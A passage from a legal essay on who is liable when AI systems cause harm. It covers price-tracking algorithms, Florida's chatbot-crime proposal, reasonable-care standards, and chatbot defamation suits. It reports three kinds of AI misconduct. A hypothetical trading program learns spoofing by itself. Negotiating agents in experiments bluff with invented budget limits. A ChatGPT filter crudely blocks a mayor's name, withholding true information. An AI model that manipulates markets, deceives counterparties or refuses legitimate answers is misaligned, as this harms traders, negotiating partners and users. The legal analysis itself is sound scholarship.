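Parity treats each program as if it were a manager who checks the competitor's website every morning and adjusts his own prices. Both managers have noticed that price cuts start price wars, so they avoid cutting prices, but they have never spoken. The main US law against price fixing, section 1 of the Sherman Act, requires an agreement, and the Supreme Court said in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993) that this kind of parallel pricing is "not in itself unlawful". The managers usually would not have broken antitrust law, so parity gives no reason to hold companies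 liable when their programs price the same way.

Customers pay the higher price either way. Algorithms may also make the problem more common, because they can track many competitors at once and respond immediately, while people find it hard to coordinate silently in a market with many firms. These are reasons to change antitrust law, perhaps for people as well as programs, but they do not rest on parity.

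### The careful firm

Version C, where the firm tested the program carefully, is the hardest case for Diamantis's rule. The firm would be liable for spoofing even though nobody there intended it, foresaw it or was careless. Critics could call this strict liability under another name. Diamantis himself opposes strict criminal liability for algorithmic harms because he thinks punishment without blame weakens the criminal law's authority.

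He can answer that prosecutors would still have to prove intent from the program's behaviour. If the program cancelled orders because of a random fault, the pattern would not look like spoofing and the firm would not be guilty. His rule therefore differs in form from strict liability, but it does little to help staff who could not have foreseen what the program would learn.

A better reply is that American law already holds careful employers responsible for their employees' crimes. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a hotel's purchasing agent threatened to stop buying from a supplier that refused to contribute to a local association. His manager had told him not to take part in the boycott, which company policy also forbade. A federal appeals court still upheld Hilton's conviction. If a company can be guilty even when an employee disobeyed clear instructions, it is hard to see why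 careful testing should excuse it when a program does the same thing.

But the reply shows only that the new rule would be consistent with respondeat superior, an old rule that Diamantis himself rejects. He told Corporate Crime Reporter that it "cuts the wrong lines". The Hilton case also involved a human wrongdoer, which matters to anyone who thinks a conviction should express blame. However, control is a stronger reason to hold a company liable for its programs than for its people, because the company can retrain its software or switch off every copy at once.

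US sentencing guidelines can reduce a convicted company's fine if it had an effective programme for preventing and detecting crime, and judges could give similar credit for testing an algorithm. The firm in Version C might then pay a smaller fine, but it would still have a conviction.

For wrongs that require only negligence, Diamantis's *Reasonable AI* proposes that an algorithm is negligent if it causes injury more often than the combined average for all humans and AI systems doing the same activity. Uber's test cars had driven only a few million miles before the fatal Tempe crash, while American roads average roughly one death per hundred million miles. One death is too few to establish a rate, but the comparison shows how the test would work. The test would not apply to the trading firm, because spoofing requires intent.

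### Florida's proposal

On 8 September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that he had already sued OpenAI, accusing it of facilitating a deadly shooting at Florida State University. According to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), the proposal would cover companies that own, control or distribute an AI system, including any that can in practice decide how it is designed, trained and deployed or how its safety settings work. A convicted company might have to pay fines and compensate victims, and a court could appoint a monitor or, in some cases, suspend the business. Uthmeier's office did not release the full text with the announcement.

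Uthmeier's reasoning resembles Diamantis's. "They design, they control, and they significantly profit from these AI chatbots," he said, as quoted in FOX 13's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*. But the proposal as reported does not require both control and benefit, so it could reach a company that only distributes a chatbot and cannot change how it behaves. Diamantis's test would exclude such a company.

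The proposal also addresses cases where a human is plainly guilty, such as someone who plans a shooting with a chatbot's help, and the question is whether the company is guilty too. In the trading example, there may be no guilty human. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* reports that companies would be liable if their products "aid or abet" a crime. A human helper normally aids or abets a crime only if they intend to assist it. Under parity, a court would ask whether an employee who gave the same answers in the same conversation would have had that intent. An employee who answered a harmless-looking question about a campus timetable would not, but one who kept advising a customer after he had announced a plan to kill might.

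Uthmeier's office is also investigating how far executives were involved in what the chatbots did, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). "What intentionality was there?" he asked. If the final bill requires proof that an executive knew of the danger, it will be closer to the present rule than to Diamantis's. But if it treats the chatbot's own conduct as enough to establish the company's intent, Florida will have adopted the central part of Diamantis's idea.

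## Judging the company by reasonable care instead of intent

Diamantis still requires intent and looks for it in the company's software. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin propose relaxing that requirement.

### From liberty to reasonable care

Their argument starts from the claim that AI programs, at least today's, do not have intentions the way humans do. The lack of intentions need not prevent liability, because courts often decide cases without knowing what anyone really thought. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), which Gervais and Nay discuss, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct would have seemed serious to a reasonable person.

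Ayres and Balkin then ask why the law doesn't use objective standards everywhere. They think the best reasons are to protect human liberty and to avoid deterring innocent conduct. Their main example is *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman had sent a singer hundreds of Facebook messages, and Colorado convicted him on the ground that a reasonable person would find them threatening. The Supreme Court set the conviction aside and required proof that he was at least reckless about whether the messages would be taken as threats. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that people who are unsure what the law forbids may hold back lawful speech.

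Ayres and Balkin conclude that the reasons for a subjective standard do not apply to a program, because it has no liberty to lose and does not keep quiet for fear of a lawsuit.

This reasoning suits free speech law better than criminal law in general. In *Morissette*, the Supreme Court required intent because of what it means to call someone a thief, not to avoid deterring scrap dealers. A conviction also falls on a firm and sometimes on its staff, who do have liberty and reputations to lose. The argument is therefore stronger for civil liability, which both of Ayres and Balkin's worked examples involve.

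They draw two proposals from it. The law should presume that programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. It should also require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use a program wherever it would otherwise require purpose, knowledge or recklessness. If the law already demands more than reasonable care from humans, as it does of a trustee managing someone's money, a company that gives the job to a program must meet that higher standard. Under their scheme, replacing a person with a program should never reduce the duty of care.

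### Two proposals, one careful firm

The proposals usually lead to the same result. In Version B of the trading example, the firm carelessly skipped testing, and spoofing was a foreseeable result of rewarding a program only for profit. Under tracing, a firm that never checks its program is usually safe. The duty of care also removes this weakness by making the firm liable for skipping the tests.

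In Version C, where the firm tested carefully, the proposals can lead to different results. Byrd's experiment suggests that spoofing is foreseeable when a learning program can place and cancel orders, so a court could presume that the program intended it. The firm is then liable despite its tests if it answers for the program as it would for an employee, but not if the court asks only whether it took reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin do not discuss a case like this, but they decide both of their examples by reasonable care, which suggests that they would not hold the careful firm liable.

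The law may need both proposals to deal with spoofing. A false accusation hurts its victim whatever the speaker was thinking, so a court can identify the harm first and then ask whether the company took reasonable care. But cancelling an order is lawful unless the trader meant to cancel it from the start. A court would have to presume or infer that intent before it could find that the program had spoofed, and only then could it ask whether the firm had done enough to prevent it.

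American prosecutors would have trouble using the presumption. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), a judge told the jury that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts. The Supreme Court held the instruction unconstitutional because it could relieve the prosecution of its duty to prove intent. Congress could avoid this problem by making carelessness with a program an offence in itself, much as the Hawley–Murphy bill would for developers of agents that hack.

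### Defamation by chatbot

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to list a senator's crimes and it invents several, with dates. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public figures in the United States can win a defamation case only by proving "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether a chatbot acted with actual malice. They compare it to a defectively designed product, not to a journalist, because it generates text on request and doesn't research a story. In their view, its designers should be liable if they were careless in choosing training data, filtering harmful output, testing the model or updating it as problems emerged. Designers should also warn users when the risk of a false and damaging answer is high, but a warning would not excuse a careless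 design. If one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third offers it to the public, each company's duty depends on its role.

A journalist who carelessly accuses the senator of fraud would not be liable, but a developer whose careless design led an AI to make the same accusation would be. Parity between AI and people cannot explain this difference, since a newspaper would not be liable if its reporter made the same careless mistake. Ayres and Balkin justify the difference by pointing to the purpose of the actual malice rule, which is to keep people from being too afraid to speak.

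They would mostly keep the ordinary rules for people who publish what a chatbot tells them. But someone who writes a prompt to get damaging claims about a public figure, true or not, would count as acting with actual malice. Other users would have to take reasonable steps to check the answer before publishing it.

One objection is that free speech law protects listeners as well as speakers. Voters may want a chatbot's answers about politicians even if the chatbot itself has no right to speak. Ayres and Balkin reply that the standard of protection is generally the same for listeners' rights as for speakers' rights. For example, a newspaper that knowingly lies about a senator cannot escape liability by showing that its readers wanted the story.

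The reply is weaker than it looks, because if the standard is the same for both sides, listeners could ask for the actual malice rule to cover chatbots too. Ayres and Balkin add that a program has no state of mind for a court to examine, but the court could examine the minds of the people at the company instead.

Developers can also become overcautious, even if their programs cannot. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had said he went to prison for bribery, when he had in fact exposed the scandal. He never sued, according to 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of such disputes. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answers when it was about to write his name. This blocked the false story, but it also kept ChatGPT from naming him as the person who exposed the scandal. A court applying a reasonable care standard would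 have to decide whether reasonable care requires a filter this crude.

### How courts have ruled so far

*Walters v. OpenAI* was apparently the first lawsuit over a defamatory chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights group. It falsely told him that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the group's money. Riehl was suspicious, and within 90 minutes he knew that ChatGPT had made it up.

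On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason in Georgia ruled for OpenAI on three grounds (Goldman 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had seen the warnings and knew that ChatGPT invented things, would not have taken the answer as fact. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone malicious. Third, he had conceded that he suffered no actual damage.

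The negligence ruling matters most for Ayres and Balkin's proposal. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot it knew would make false statements. Cason answered that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would be liable for every error, however careful it had been. She asked what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and Walters had offered no evidence on that. A plaintiff who could name a safeguard OpenAI should have used might have had a stronger case. Cason also kept the actual malice rule and treated OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors as evidence against malice.

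Goldman points out that if care is judged by industry practice, OpenAI will probably always meet the standard because it is so large that it more or less sets it, while smaller developers may not. But courts do not have to defer to industry practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges that sank in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time.

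The warnings may also carry less weight in future. Tedone (2026), in *AI one year on*, argues that as people come to trust chatbots and use them at work, it will be harder to claim that a reasonable reader would not believe them. She adds that claimants in England must also show serious harm to their reputation, which is difficult if only one person saw the answer and did not believe it.

A Delaware case has gone further than *Walters*. The activist Robby Starbuck settled a claim against Meta in August 2025 and sued Google two months later over 22 statements by its AI products, including claims that he had been accused of rape and had taken part in the Capitol riot of January 2021. Starbuck says he complained publicly from December 2023 and wrote to Google's legal department twice in the weeks before the statements appeared. On 24 July 2026, the judge refused to dismiss the case (*Starbuck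 v. Google LLC*, Adams, 2026). Starbuck only had to show at this stage that his claim was possible, so the judge did not decide whether Google had done anything wrong.

Adams kept the actual malice rule too. To win, Starbuck must eventually prove that particular people at Google who were responsible for the statements had the required state of mind. His letters may be evidence of what those people knew. Under Ayres and Balkin's rule, he would only have to show that Google's safeguards were unreasonable, and Google's failure to act on his letters would be good evidence of that.

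The solar company Wolf River Electric's lawsuit against Google in Minnesota may be a better test of reasonable care. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results, had included a claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Customers then cancelled contracts, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. If the court decides that Wolf River is not a public figure, the company will probably not have to prove actual malice. A federal court returned the case to the state courts in January 2026. By mid-November, 報新聞 had found no ruling on the merits of the case and no report of an appeal in *Walters*.

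German courts have been more willing to hold companies responsible. On 28 May 2026, a Munich court issued an interim injunction against Google because an AI Overview had wrongly connected a publishing business with subscription scams. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the court distinguished the overview from a list of links because it makes new statements that the cited pages do not contain. The court held Google responsible for those statements because it had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms. It also rejected the argument that users should check the answers themselves, whereas Cason gave weight to OpenAI's warnings.

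German law does not require fault for an injunction of this kind, so the court could stop the statements without deciding whether anyone had been careless. Damages would normally require fault. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was preparing to appeal.

### A safe harbour for copyright

Copyright infringement does not require intent, but in the United States a "willful" infringer can owe up to $150,000 per work. Ayres and Balkin argue that a language model cannot infringe willfully. They also think comparing one output with one original makes little sense when a program can produce endless new works. They would let an AI company claim fair use, the defence that permits some unlicensed copying, only if it had taken reasonable steps to reduce infringement. These could include filters that block long copied passages and a procedure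 for removing works when their owners ask. A company that met the conditions would be protected even if some copying still occurred.

### Do programs lack intentions?

Gervais and Nay see legal intent as a tool for assigning responsibility. They would therefore ask whether treating a program's conduct as intentional serves the purpose of a particular rule, and they think the premise that programs lack intentions matters less than it seems. They ran two experiments to see whether AI agents behave in ways that courts treat as signs of intent.

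In one experiment, an agent had to build a working web server with a login system despite obstacles the researchers had set up, such as missing software and corrupted files. Over 50 trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. It almost never simply repeated a failed command. It succeeded most often when all four kinds of obstacle were present, because it then abandoned its original approach entirely.

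In the other experiment, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiated a software licence 100 times. They reached agreement every time, usually in fewer than half the permitted rounds. They also bluffed, for example by claiming budget limits that were not in their instructions.

The server experiment shows persistence towards a goal that a human had set, but the issue in Versions B and C of the trading example is that the program found spoofing by itself. The bluffing is closer to this, because nobody asked for it. However, both experiments took place under controlled conditions, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed and ran them with little human steering. Gervais and Nay present this as further evidence of autonomy, but it also means that an AI system did much of the assessment of AI behaviour.

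They still reject the idea that a machine can be guilty, because punishment assumes someone who can be blamed. They would use the findings as evidence against the humans, much as the lawyer Elimu Kajunju would use the break-ins of 2026. A company that knows how agents behave and still releases one into a sensitive field without safeguards may be reckless, not just negligent. On this view, the firm in Version B looks worse with each published experiment, at least if its staff had read them.

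O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues challenge the premise more directly in *Law-Following AI*, arguing that an intention is largely a plan or disposition to pursue some end, which a program could have without feelings or experiences. They propose that the law impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons or giving them rights. Developers would have to design agents, especially those working for governments, to refuse illegal orders.

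The Israeli criminal lawyer Gabriel Hallevy went furthest, arguing in a 2010 article that an AI system could itself be criminally liable if it carried out the act and had the required state of mind. He defined knowledge as taking in facts and understanding them, and intent as having a purpose, so he thought a machine could have both. He proposed deletion in place of the death penalty and a period out of use in place of prison. On this view, a trading program that planned to cancel its orders could be guilty of spoofing. But switching it off would not compensate anyone, and the firm could train another.

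In 2019, Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch found the case for punishing AI stronger than critics assume. A conviction could express condemnation of the harm, and losing a valuable system might make its owners more careful. They still advised against it, because punishing AI could require making it a legal person, which might lead to claims for AI rights and let the humans involved avoid blame. They preferred modest changes, such as new offences of negligence in designing, testing or operating AI, and wider civil liability. Their conclusion is close to Ayres and Balkin's, though they did not reach it by assuming that machines are incapable of guilt.

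### Laws that already do without intent

The Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, S. 3554, which Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy introduced in December 2023, would have applied something like Ayres and Balkin's rule to finance. Ayres and Balkin cite it as a parallel to their copyright proposal because it would have removed the intent requirement for securities law violations committed through AI unless the person responsible "took reasonable steps" to prevent them. It would have made a firm like the one in Version B liable, but not a firm like the one in Version C. However, the bill covered securities, and the firm in the example trades futures, which mostly fall under a separate statute. The bill never came to a vote and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

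California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, is narrower. If someone sues over harm caused by AI, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation, or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or partly someone else's fault. The law also leaves intent requirements in place, so a firm accused of fraud could still argue that nobody there meant to deceive.

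The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects in their products, even if they were not careless and did not intend harm. It treats software, including AI, as a product. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after its release. They can also presume a defect if the technology is so complex that the victim would have excessive difficulty proving one. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the rules, which apply to products placed on the market after that date. The European Commission had also proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

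Under the directive, a manufacturer can be liable even if it tested its product carefully, but it can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses, so the directive would not help traders who had bought at inflated prices.
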